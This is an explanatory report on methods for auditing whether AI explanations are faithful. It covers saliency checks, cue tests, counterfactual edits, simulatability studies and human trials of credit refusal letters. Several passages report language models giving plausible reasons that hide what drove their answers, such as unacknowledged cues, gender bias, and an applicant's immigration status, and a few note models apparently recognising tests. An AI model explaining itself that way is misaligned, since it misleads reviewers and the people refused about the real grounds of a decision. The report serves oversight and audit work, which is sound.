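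Some maps changed when the model's weights became random, but those made by a method called Guided Backpropagation hardly did. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using the model. People had found these maps convincing because they outlined the object in the picture.

Later work made the checks look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the images. When the researchers used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) found that maps containing no information easily score well. The check gives a high score to any map that changes when the model changes, and random noise changes every time. Passing therefore doesn't show that a method is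 good and is a poor basis for ranking methods.

Researchers have since applied the idea to sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into features that people can label. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that features from models with random weights often scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept parts of the autoencoder at random values, and its interpretability score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87.

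A lender could run a similar check by shuffling its past customers' repayment records, training a new model on them and generating refusal letters. If these letters cite the same reasons as the real ones, the reasons have little to do with what the model learned about repayment. This check requires the lender's cooperation, but a reviewer who can only submit cases can still compare the stated reasons with randomly chosen inputs, as Blattner and colleagues did. They found that 72 per cent of LIME's neighbours were also refused, which a reviewer might have thought a fair result without knowing that random reasons achieved 67 per cent.

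### Whether a sensitive input is a reason

One objection is that a probe shows what a decision is sensitive to, not the reason for it. An extra €12,500 would have got the applicant her loan, but her income was already above average, so it would be odd to say that the lender refused her because of her income. The two matching credit records are the reverse case, because they caused the decision even though it does not change when the reviewer changes one record at a time.

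The objection is correct, but a reviewer can still use the probe to test a stated reason. If changing the inputs doesn't produce the effects that the reason implies, the statement is false or at least misleading; otherwise, it has passed one test. Choosing the main reason from several inputs that affect the result requires a comparison with other applicants, which no probe can supply. A case handler looking for mistakes doesn't need to make that choice, only to know which entries would reverse the refusal if they turned out to be wrong.

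A stated reason can be faithful to the model without being a good reason to expect default. Sudjianto and Burakov distinguish an input's contribution to a score from the information it adds about default. Once a lender knows someone's payment history and recent credit enquiries, credit use may add little information, even if the model gives it a lot of weight. A letter that names credit use would then be faithful, and a reviewer could confirm this by changing that input, but credit use would still be weak evidence that the applicant would default. To check whether a factor adds information about default, a reviewer needs repayment records, which lenders usually have only for the people they accepted.

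A probe also cannot reveal why the lender chose its inputs. The lender might have included time at the address because settled customers repay more often, or because it wanted fewer immigrant customers. The scores would be the same either way, so a reviewer who suspects the second motive has to look at the lender's development records and question the people who built the model.

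## Checking explanations that language models write about themselves

Suppose the invented lender starts using a language model that reads the letter each applicant sends with the form, recommends approval or refusal, and writes a paragraph of reasons. A letter has no fixed list of inputs that a reviewer could change one at a time, and the model may give different answers to the same letter on different runs.

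Unlike the figures that LIME or SHAP calculate, a language model's explanation of its own answer comes from the same process that produces the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the model has no separate record of how it reached the answer. The explanation may still be right, but its fluency isn't evidence that it is.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers asked it 100 times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70 per cent of the time. One explanation favoured the younger candidate for her problem-solving skills, and another favoured the older one for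 her life and work experience. None of the explanations mentioned gender. Each would have seemed reasonable to a reader who saw only one version of the question.

### Planting a cue

In a cue test, the reviewer adds something to the input that should not matter and checks whether the explanation mentions it. For the lender, the cue could be a note on the application saying "The branch manager expects to refuse this one." The reviewer runs each application several times with the note and several times without it, then picks out those where the note changed the recommendation. If the written reasons for these cite credit use but never the note, they omit something that changed the recommendation. The reviewer can also run the test in reverse by removing a remark from a real file.

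*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, made the problem widely known. The models they tested built plausible arguments for whichever answer a cue favoured, without mentioning the cue. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic ran cue tests on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and found that these models also used cues without acknowledging them.

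An explanation can fail in the opposite way too, by blaming a cue that made no difference. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, therefore combine two rates:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that a second language model can identify from the reasoning. Specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly identifies as not cue-driven. If the reasoning always gave the cue as the cause of the answer, recall would be 100 per cent, but specificity and the score would both be zero. On one set of logic questions, recall for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, was only 12 per cent before the researchers trained it to do better.

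A reviewer's findings depend heavily on whether they can read a model's reasoning or only its final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which misleading hints had influenced the answers of 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4 per cent of cases, the model acknowledged the hint only in the reasoning before its answer, and in 11.8 per cent it did not acknowledge the hint anywhere. A reviewer who saw only the final answers would have found an acknowledgement in about a third of cases, compared with nearly nine in ten for one who also saw the reasoning.

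*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) found that a hint could affect the answer through written reasoning that never mentioned it, so a missing acknowledgement doesn't prove that the reasoning was irrelevant to the answer. This makes little difference to a case handler, who still cannot tell from the text that the note mattered. The language model that the paper's researchers used to detect mentions of the hint had a precision of 36 per cent and a recall of 31 per cent, so reviewers who automate this step should check a sample by hand.

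Good results on planted cues may not carry over to ordinary cases. Hase and Potts trained models to write reasoning that would let an observer predict the models' answers to changed inputs. On questions with planted cues, the observer's score rose by 31 to 48 points, depending on the question set. On ordinary related questions, accuracy rose by about 2 points, and training on one kind of question did not help with the other. Training on cues that favour an answer also did little to improve results on cues that count against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. A provider could therefore report a very high cue score for a model whose explanations on ordinary questions had hardly improved.

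A cue test also requires cues that change the model's answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that cues do this less and less often with capable models, which leaves fewer cases to examine. If the manager's note never changes a recommendation, the reviewer learns that the model resists such notes, but not whether its explanations are true.

### Editing the facts of a case

The procedure that Matton and colleagues propose needs no planted cue. It compares the facts that change a model's answers with the facts that its explanations present as reasons:

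1. A second language model lists the concepts in a case, such as a patient's symptoms or a candidate's age, along with plausible alternatives.
2. It rewrites the case with one concept changed or removed and everything else the same.
3. The researchers run the original and each rewritten case 50 times.
4. They calculate how far each edit shifts the answers, which is the concept's causal effect.
5. They count how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered, and correlate this rate with the causal effect.

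The causal effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

effect = sum over answers of p(edited) × ln[p(edited) / p(original)]

If a concept has several alternative values, the researchers average the effect over them. Suppose that the lender's model recommends refusing one applicant in 80 per cent of runs. Her letter mentions a missed payment, a recent move and her arrival from another country last year. The reviewer removes each fact in turn:

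| Fact removed | Refusals afterwards | Causal effect | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 50% | 0.22 | 90% |
| Recent move | 75% | 0.01 | 70% |
| Arrival from abroad | 40% | 0.38 | 0% |

The correlation between the last two columns is about −0.7, where 1 would mean that the explanations cite facts in proportion to their effects. The table is more useful than this score because it shows that the explanations leave out the fact with the largest effect, the applicant's immigration.

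Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the estimates are too uncertain to rank the models. The 90 per cent interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 0.42 to 1.

The individual cases are more informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale, one of them asks for help with the measurements, and the model is asked who is generally incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that this could not be determined, and the two GPT models explained that the actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help, although his action was no less ambiguous. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered the models' safety training. Their original answer was sensible,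 but their explanation omitted the influence of the men's wealth.

GPT-3.5 had the highest score, but it hid social bias more often than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o's omissions more often concerned safety training. An auditor looking for discrimination might therefore prefer GPT-4o despite its lower score.

On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were lower, between 0.30 and 0.50. One question concerned an underweight patient who had collapsed and was refusing treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, 0.32, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. All three models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but the procedure works on any model that a reviewer can query.

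The method depends on the quality of the edits. The researchers found that the model writing them occasionally made mistakes, and the method can fail when concepts are correlated. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that applying it to breast cancer records produced patients with medically inconsistent details. Editing one concept at a time also misses causes that matter only in combination, as with the two credit agencies that reported the same missed payment.

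### Predicting answers to changed inputs

Counterfactual simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the system's output on changed inputs. The observer sees a question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the new answer first without the explanation and then with it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* expresses the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

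normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, the normalised gain is one third, because the explanation has removed a third of the errors.

The paper tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Most of the changed cases were real records that differed from the original in one or two features, which avoids impossible cases. Every model's explanations helped the five other language models that acted as observers, with normalised gains of 11 to 37 per cent.

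Other studies found anything from almost no gain to a much larger one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) studied yes-or-no questions, with both people and language models as observers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared several kinds of explanation for a reading-comprehension task.

| Study | Observer | Changed input | Gain in accuracy |
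|---|---|---|---|
| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | Five language models | Similar case, mostly a real record | 4 to 11 points |
| Hase and Potts, before training | Language model | Related question, chosen to be hard to predict | 1.5 points on two datasets |
| Hong and Roth, January | 28 people | Reworded or altered question | 2 points |
| Hong and Roth, January | Weaker language model | Same | About 30 points |
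| Hong and Roth, January | Stronger language model | Same | About 15 points |
| Hong and Roth, June, step-by-step reasoning | Language model | Another question about the same passage | 18 to 24 points |
| Hong and Roth, June, explanation after the answer | Language model | Same | 3 to 4 points |

Part of the disagreement comes from the observers. A strong observer already predicts many of the model's answers without help, so an explanation can add less. The choice of questions also matters. Hase and Potts kept only questions on which the observer and the model disagreed about the right answer, so the observer could not predict the model's answer by solving the question itself.

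The result for human observers may matter most for oversight. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent (14 more correct predictions out of 700), which could easily be chance, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. A language model acting as observer agreed with people's predictions only about 60 per cent of the time. So a provider that reports a large gain measured with a language model has not shown that a case handler would benefit.

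A gain in prediction also doesn't prove that the explanation describes the model. In the June study, the observer predicted a model's answers better even when it read a different model's reasoning. Reasoning by the open-weight model Llama raised the observer's accuracy by 24 points when it was predicting Llama's answers, and by an average of 18 points when it was predicting those of the other two models. Most of the benefit seems to have come from information about the passage that would help anyone answer the questions. A reviewer can check for this by using another model's explanation of the same answer as a control.

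*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compared models' explanations of themselves with explanations written by other models, and found that the models' own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points in normalised gain. The paper concludes that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The evidence on this is mixed. Either way, the outside models' explanations were nearly as informative, so a reviewer who distrusts the provider's explanations could use another model to generate some for comparison.

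Fluent writing did not help much either. In the June study, Hong and Roth used an attribution method to find the sentence that had most influenced an answer. Quoting that sentence in a fixed template improved predictions by 10 to 17 points. When a language model rewrote the same evidence as smooth prose, the improvement was about 2 points.

Even when explanations improve observers' predictions on average, some can mislead them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, whereas an observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would not swerve.

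Whether larger models explain themselves better depends on the test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer changed. Each doubling of model size was associated with a 12-point rise in the share of edits that worked. In Hase and Potts's cue test, however, before training, a model with 235 billion parameters scored the same as one with 4 billion. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, larger models did better within two open-weight families, but commercial models showed no clear trend. A reviewer should therefore not assume that a larger model's explanations are more reliable.

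### CHIVE and the renamed parameters

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, start with odd behaviour and look for its cause, whereas the tests above start with an explanation and check it. Their automated system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. A second language model picks out unexpected behaviour, proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt and rerunning the first model. A separate judge then rates how well the experiments support the conclusion.

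In one case, a short piece of code contained a function called randomNum with two parameters, max and min. The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min. With max set to 10 and min set to 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 runs.

CHIVE renamed the parameters a and b without changing what the code did. The error then appeared in only 1 of 30 runs. Other names that suggest a range, such as upper and lower, also triggered the error, while multiplier and offset suppressed it. This supports the explanation that Gemma relied on the meaning of the names instead of working through the arithmetic. An explanation that the code was merely confusing would not have predicted which names would suppress the error.

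Karvonen and colleagues then used such experiments to test three interpretability tools meant to describe what is happening inside a model: activation oracles, which answer questions about its internal activity; natural-language autoencoders, which describe that activity in words; and sparse autoencoders. For each of 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and the edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It made these estimates with and without each tool.

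None of the tools helped. The researchers measured AUROC, the chance that Opus would rate a randomly chosen successful edit higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, where 0.5 means guessing. Across all the settings they tried, the tools changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and none of the differences was distinguishable from zero. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google and with a second target model.

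The tools' output usually described both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but almost never linked them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases. Similar tools have helped auditors find hidden habits that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Such habits stand out because they are unrelated to the conversation, whereas the parameter names were already visible.

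The tools may still be useful. A reviewer would normally just run the edited prompt, and the researchers treat their test as a stand-in for questions that no edit can answer, such as whether a model privately suspected it was being tested. But a provider that offers these tools' descriptions as evidence of why its model gave a particular answer should have to show that the descriptions improve predictions.

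The study also found no sign that models have special access to their own workings, contrary to the conclusion in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A small model trained to predict its own behaviour did no better than a different small model trained on the same data. Both results may be right, because *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* examined explanations that models give without special training, while this study examined yes-or-no predictions after training.

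When models were trained to write open-ended explanations, their explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. A self-explanation that suggests a way to verify it is therefore not reliable evidence until someone carries out the check.

### True reasons that lead to bad advice

Language models also explain decisions made by other systems. These explanations can give completely correct reasons and still lead the reader to waste time and money. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested 20 models on denied requests under seven sets of rules, including those for US food assistance, public housing and student aid.

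In one case, a family had assets above the $100,000 limit for public housing and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal. The model Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the assets were too high. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, the agency would still refuse the application because of the home.

The paper's measure, recourse validity, is whether changing the facts an explanation cites could reverse the decision. When several reasons each justify a refusal, the explanation must cite at least one fact from every reason. The same applies to the lender's two matching credit records, because correcting only one would not change the decision.

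The strongest commercial models met this standard for 92 to 99 per cent of denials that had several reasons, and the smallest open models for 23 to 70 per cent. Performance fell as the number of reasons grew, and the commercial models averaged 84 per cent on denials with four or more. Letting open models reason before answering raised the rates of four of them on denials with several reasons from 40–77 per cent to 89–99 per cent.

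A reviewer who only checks whether the reasons are true would miss these failures. Of the explanations that correctly stated at least one complete reason, 37 per cent still left the person refused. Three language models acting as judges rated 84 to 89 per cent of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but these ratings barely separated useful explanations from useless ones. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge separated them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97, while the weakest scored only 0.67. A reviewer should therefore test the judge before relying on it.

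Even recourse validity is a lenient measure, because it counts an explanation as valid if any change to the cited facts would work, including changes the explanation doesn't suggest. When 13 models addressed the applicant directly, their advice worked as written in only 8 to 56 per cent of cases. Asking models for every rule that caused the refusal helped every open model that had much room to improve. The paper recommends building explanations from the decision rules. Without the text of the rules, one strong open model's score fell from 97 to 58 per cent.

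Under the three sets of benefit rules, between 45 and 86 per cent of denials with several reasons rested at least partly on facts that applicants could not reasonably change, so no advice could have helped them. The study did not measure whether models told applicants this. A reviewer should include such cases in tests, because an applicant who receives hopeful advice may spend months on changes that cannot help.

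### Reasoning steps that don't affect the answer

Zhao and colleagues look for decorative steps in a model's written reasoning by slightly changing the numbers in a step and asking the model to answer immediately. They measure how much this raises or lowers the probability of the model's original answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps also changed. The step's score is the average size of the two effects.

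The second measurement detects backup steps, which the model relies on when earlier steps are wrong. Suppose changing a step lowers the probability of the answer from 95 to 94 per cent when the earlier steps are intact, but from 60 to 20 per cent when they contain errors. The effects are 0.01 and 0.40, and the score is about 0.2. The first measurement alone would make the step look irrelevant.

On a set of mathematics problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. The share was about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and about 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B, both larger models. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of Nemotron's accuracy, but removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

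These percentages don't mean that a third or more of the reasoning is false, because a correct calculation may have no effect if the model has already reached an answer. Altering numbers also suits mathematics better than a paragraph about an applicant's circumstances. To run the test, a reviewer must be able to edit the model's reasoning and read the probabilities of its answers, and an ordinary user of a commercial model usually can't do either.

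### Are these tests fair to language models?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests that change the input are unsuitable for self-explanations. Language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, and a missing comma can change the answer. Their answers may reflect what they learned in training rather than the input. Edited text may also look unnatural and trigger a refusal, or contain patterns that would not occur in a real case.

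The first two complaints are good reasons not to trust a single changed answer. The usual remedy is to run both versions many times and add control edits that don't change the meaning. With 30 runs of each version, a rate near 50 per cent can easily shift by 13 points by chance, but the fall from 26 errors to 1 in the renamed-parameter case is far too large to be chance. If a control edit that rewords an applicant's letter moves the refusal rate by 10 points and removing her country of origin moves it by 12, the reviewer has little evidence that her country of origin affected the decision.

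The test is meant to detect when a model ignores the input that its explanation cites. If an explanation attributes a refusal to a missed payment, the reviewer can remove the missed payment from the letter. If the refusal rate stays the same, the payment probably wasn't the reason. The reviewer only has to check that the letter doesn't contain the same information elsewhere. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that ignoring the input in this way can itself be evidence of an unfaithful explanation.

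The complaint about artificial inputs is harder to answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids most of the problem by using real records, but two real letters rarely differ in only one fact, so reviewers will usually have to write their own edits and have someone who knows the subject read them. Karvonen and colleagues had a second agent repeat each edit from a short description of it, and about 90 per cent of the results held up. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also reports occasional signs that models recognised the test, in which case they might behave differently with real applicants.

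Herrewijnen and colleagues prefer to judge explanations by whether they help people act well. But they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their approach still requires testing faithfulness. Changing the model's inputs remains the most direct way for an outsider to test it.

### What a reviewer can do with query access

A reviewer who can only submit text and read the answers can run every test in this section except the one for decorative steps and those that read a model's internal activity. Computing costs are modest. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a thorough CHIVE investigation at about $1.90, excluding the cost of running the model being investigated.

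Claude Opus costs $5 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $25 per million output tokens. As a rough estimate, if each run uses 1,000 input and 500 output tokens, it costs 1.75 cents.

| Test | Example for the lender | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 100 letters with and without the manager's note, 10 runs each | 2,000 | $35 |
| Edited facts | 30 letters, each with 5 edited versions, 50 runs per version | 9,000 | $158 |
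| Simulatability | 500 pairs of letters, one run each | 1,000 | $18 |
| Advice | 100 refused letters, changed as the explanation advises, 10 runs each | 1,000 | $18 |
| One odd answer | The original and 10 to 15 edits, 30 runs each | 330 to 480 | $6 to $8 |

A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer would cost about 27 cents a run, so the test with edited facts would cost roughly $2,400. The table also leaves out the cost of the second model that writes edits and of the observers in the simulatability test. Human observers would be the largest expense. A reviewer would need roughly 4,500 human predictions with the explanation and another 4,500 without it to distinguish a 2-point gain, like the one in Hong and Roth's January study, from chance. Fewer would be enough if the same people judged the same cases both ways.

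A reviewer with little time could start with the advice test for refused applicants, because it directly measures what those applicants would experience. For suspected discrimination, editing facts is a better start. In either case, asking the provider for the model's full reasoning is worthwhile, because in the cue tests the final answer often left out an influence that the reasoning acknowledged. If the provider also offers evidence from inside the model, the reviewer can ask it to predict in writing how the model will respond to a set of edited letters, and then run those letters through the model.

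## Testing whether explanations help people find errors

An explanation can pass every check on a system's inputs and still not help a case handler decide whether a refusal was wrong. An auditor can test this with a randomised trial, giving the explanation to only some of the reviewers and counting how many known mistakes each group catches.

### Setting up the trial

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the invented lender's refusal letters help its case handlers. She would take these steps:

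1. Recruit people who do the real task. Here they are the lender's own handlers, working with their usual files, tools and time limits.
2. Collect refusals that she has checked and found right, and place seeded errors (known mistakes) among them.
3. Run the faulty cases through the lender's system, so that each comes with the letter the lender would really have sent.
4. Assign handlers at random to receive no explanation, the real explanation or a placebo explanation.
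5. Score the wrong refusals and the right ones separately.

She needs several types of seeded error, because a letter can expose one type and hide another. For the applicant who scored 35, she could use these:

- The missed payment belongs to another customer. Without it, the applicant would score 65.
- The credit agency has an old credit limit on file, so her credit use appears as 60 per cent when it is 5. With the right figure, she would score 62.5.
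- The missed payment is hers, but it happened because the lender's own system rejected her transfer. The formula has no input for this.

Anyone can confirm the first two errors by recalculating the score. The third refusal is wrong only if the formula should have considered why the payment was missed. To judge cases like this, the auditor needs a standard from outside the formula, such as the agreed verdict of several experienced handlers who take no further part in the trial.

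The third step matters because a letter written for the trial could reveal the error. The lender's real letter would list the missed payment as a reason for refusal whether or not the payment was the applicant's.

The auditor also has to count how often each group reverses correct refusals, because a handler who reverses every refusal will catch every error. She can then use the payoffs she fixed beforehand to judge whether catching more errors is worth reversing more correct refusals.

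A high rate of agreement with wrong outputs also means little without a baseline. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers judged whether examples of praise for students were effective. When GPT-4's verdict was wrong, tutors who saw it gave the same wrong answer 66 per cent of the time. When tutors saw no verdict, they still got 52 per cent of these cases wrong. Only the 14-point difference can be due to overreliance, which means accepting AI advice that is wrong.

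### What the placebo group adds

A letter may change what a handler does regardless of its content, because reading it takes time and a confident text can make a refusal seem better justified. Suppose handlers catch 50 per cent of the errors with no explanation, 60 per cent with the real letter and 59 per cent with a placebo. The real letter has helped, but almost any letter would have helped about as much, and the lender might get the same gain by asking handlers to pause before deciding.

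The idea of a placebo explanation comes from psychology. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz found in 1978 that people let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier about as readily when she gave an empty reason (she had to make copies) as when she gave a real one. The empty reason stopped working when she had many pages to copy, so a placebo explanation that sways people in a casual online task may have less effect when more is at stake.

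Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, studied people learning chess tactics. After a wrong move in practice, an AI assistant recommended the right one. One group also read a real explanation, such as that the move "forks the king and rook with your pawn". A second group read a placebo, which said only that the move was the most advantageous, and a third read no explanation. On later puzzles without help, scores averaged 0.129 after real explanations, 0.102 after placebos and 0.110 after none. Only the difference between real explanations and placebos was statistically significant. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups.

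During practice, however, the placebo group scored significantly higher than the group with no explanation. If the trial had ended there, the researchers could have wrongly concluded that an empty text had taught people chess. The final scores are also less reliable than they look, because the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts after people didn't finish, took too long or made too many mistakes. Discarding data after randomisation can leave groups that are no longer comparable.

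Placebos can also affect how readily people follow an AI. In their pension paper, Shymanski and colleagues review one earlier experiment in which placebos strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier and another in which placebos led to misplaced trust.

An auditor can make a placebo explanation by restating the outcome ("Your application did not meet our criteria") or by using the explanation from another case. An explanation from another case has a realistic length and tone, but in a credit file the handler may notice that the figures belong to someone else and become suspicious, so restating the outcome is safer there.

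*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested swapped explanations of electricity forecasts on two language models instead of human readers. The models estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right 45 per cent of the time without an explanation, 48 per cent with the real one and 46 per cent with one written for a different week, differences that could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose slightly with either explanation, though the rise with the swapped one fell just short of statistical significance. This is weak evidence about people, but it is relevant to an auditor who plans to have a language model do the reviewing.

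### How many judgements the trial needs

Suppose handlers without an explanation catch half the seeded errors, and the auditor wants to be able to detect an improvement to 60 per cent. The usual convention is to accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and a 20 per cent risk of missing one that does. The number of judgements each group must make on wrong refusals is then:

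n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.6, this gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 384. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the auditor should plan for about 390. If she compares the real explanation with both the placebo and no explanation, and tightens the significance threshold for the two comparisons, she needs about 470.

These figures assume that the judgements are independent, as they would be if 390 different handlers each judged one wrong refusal. Few lenders employ that many. When one handler judges several cases, the results tend to resemble each other, because some handlers are more careful than others. With m wrong cases per handler, the auditor has to multiply the number of judgements by:

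1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. The table assumes that it is 0.1.

| Wrong refusals per handler | Judgements per group | Handlers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 390 |
| 5 | 550 | 110 |
| 10 | 740 | 75 |
| 20 | 1,130 | 57 |
| 40 | 1,910 | 48 |

Giving each handler more cases soon stops helping. At this correlation, the auditor needs at least 39 handlers per group, however many files each handler reads. The table leaves out the correct refusals, which handlers also have to read. If a quarter of the refusals are wrong, a handler has to read 40 files to judge 10 wrong ones.

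Many published trials collect far fewer judgements of wrong AI answers than this, although those judgements matter most for oversight. A trial with 20 people per group and four wrong answers each has 80 such judgements per group. It would reliably detect only a very large effect, so a result of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that an explanation is decorative.

### The FCA experiment

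The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, published a trial large enough to detect much smaller effects. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each person read about five credit card applications, imagined being the applicant, and accepted or challenged the lender's decision. Participants knew the lender had used an algorithm that could make errors, and they earned money for each right answer.

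The researchers assigned participants at random to one of four kinds of letter:

- The data-centric letter listed all six items of data available to the algorithm, including any it had not used. It gave the source of each item and the average for past applicants.
- The features-based letter listed only the items the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it had raised or lowered the chance of approval.
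- The combined letter listed the same items as the features-based one and added their sources and averages.
- The fourth letter added the exact decision rule to the combined letter, for example that the lender accepts anyone with no late payments and no debt collection accounts in the past 24 months.

Every group received an explanation. The researchers used the data-centric letter as the control because they thought that asking people to judge a decision they had been told nothing about would not be very informative.

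All participants saw the same five applicants. The lender had rightly accepted one and rightly refused another. It had wrongly refused the other three:

- One letter said that a debt collector had opened an account against the applicant, but the applicant's profile showed none. This was the only error that participants could check directly.
- The algorithm had refused someone solely because of debt collection accounts, although the applicant earned £180,000 and was using only 11 per cent of the available credit.
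- The algorithm had failed to consider relevant facts about the last applicant, including an income of £280,000.

The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports that the study needed 2,215 people per group to detect a change of 5 percentage points from a starting rate of 50 per cent. Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many people. The researchers also set a stricter significance threshold because they compared three letters with the control. Each participant saw each type of error only once, so repeated judgements did not weaken the results for any single case.

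The table gives the percentage for the data-centric letter and the difference in percentage points for each of the others. Differences of 2 points or more are statistically significant.

| | Data-centric | Features-based | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right judgements, all five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Right acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Right refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
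| Wrong input data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant factor ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Could name the most important factor | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Found the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The letters that revealed more of the algorithm's logic made people better at naming its most important factor and more confident that they could challenge it, but worse at noticing that the logic was bad. An auditor who had asked only whether people could name that factor and how confident they felt would have ranked the data-centric letter last, even though people judged the decisions best with it.

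Challenges fell only when the error was in the algorithm's reasoning. In all four groups, about 6 or 7 per cent of people challenged the correct refusal and more than nine in ten challenged the refusal based on wrong data, so people had not become less willing to challenge decisions in general.

Adding the decision rule to the combined letter did the clearest harm. With nothing else changed, detection fell from 71 to 59 per cent where the algorithm had relied on one factor, from 36 to 31 per cent where it had ignored a relevant one, and from 95 to 93 per cent where the data were wrong.

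The overall ranking depends on the mix of errors. Wrong data caused one of the three wrong refusals in the experiment. If it caused four in five of a real lender's wrong refusals, and the two kinds of bad logic caused one in ten each, the features-based letter's gain of 2 points on wrong data would roughly cancel its losses on bad logic. A lender and a regulator could draw different conclusions from the same trial if they disagreed about which errors are common.

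### Why showing the logic might hide its faults

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that people find simple errors more easily when they have less to read. The features-based and combined letters had fewer rows than the data-centric letter in these cases, so a wrong entry stood out more. They warn that this advantage could reverse for an algorithm that uses many inputs, because those two letters give more details about each input.

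The other hypothesis is that once people know the rule, they look for confirmation that the lender followed it and forget to ask whether it makes sense. This would explain why people did so much worse when the rule was added, and why they still felt more confident. In the two cases of bad logic, the lender had followed its rule correctly, so anyone who checked only that would have accepted the refusal.

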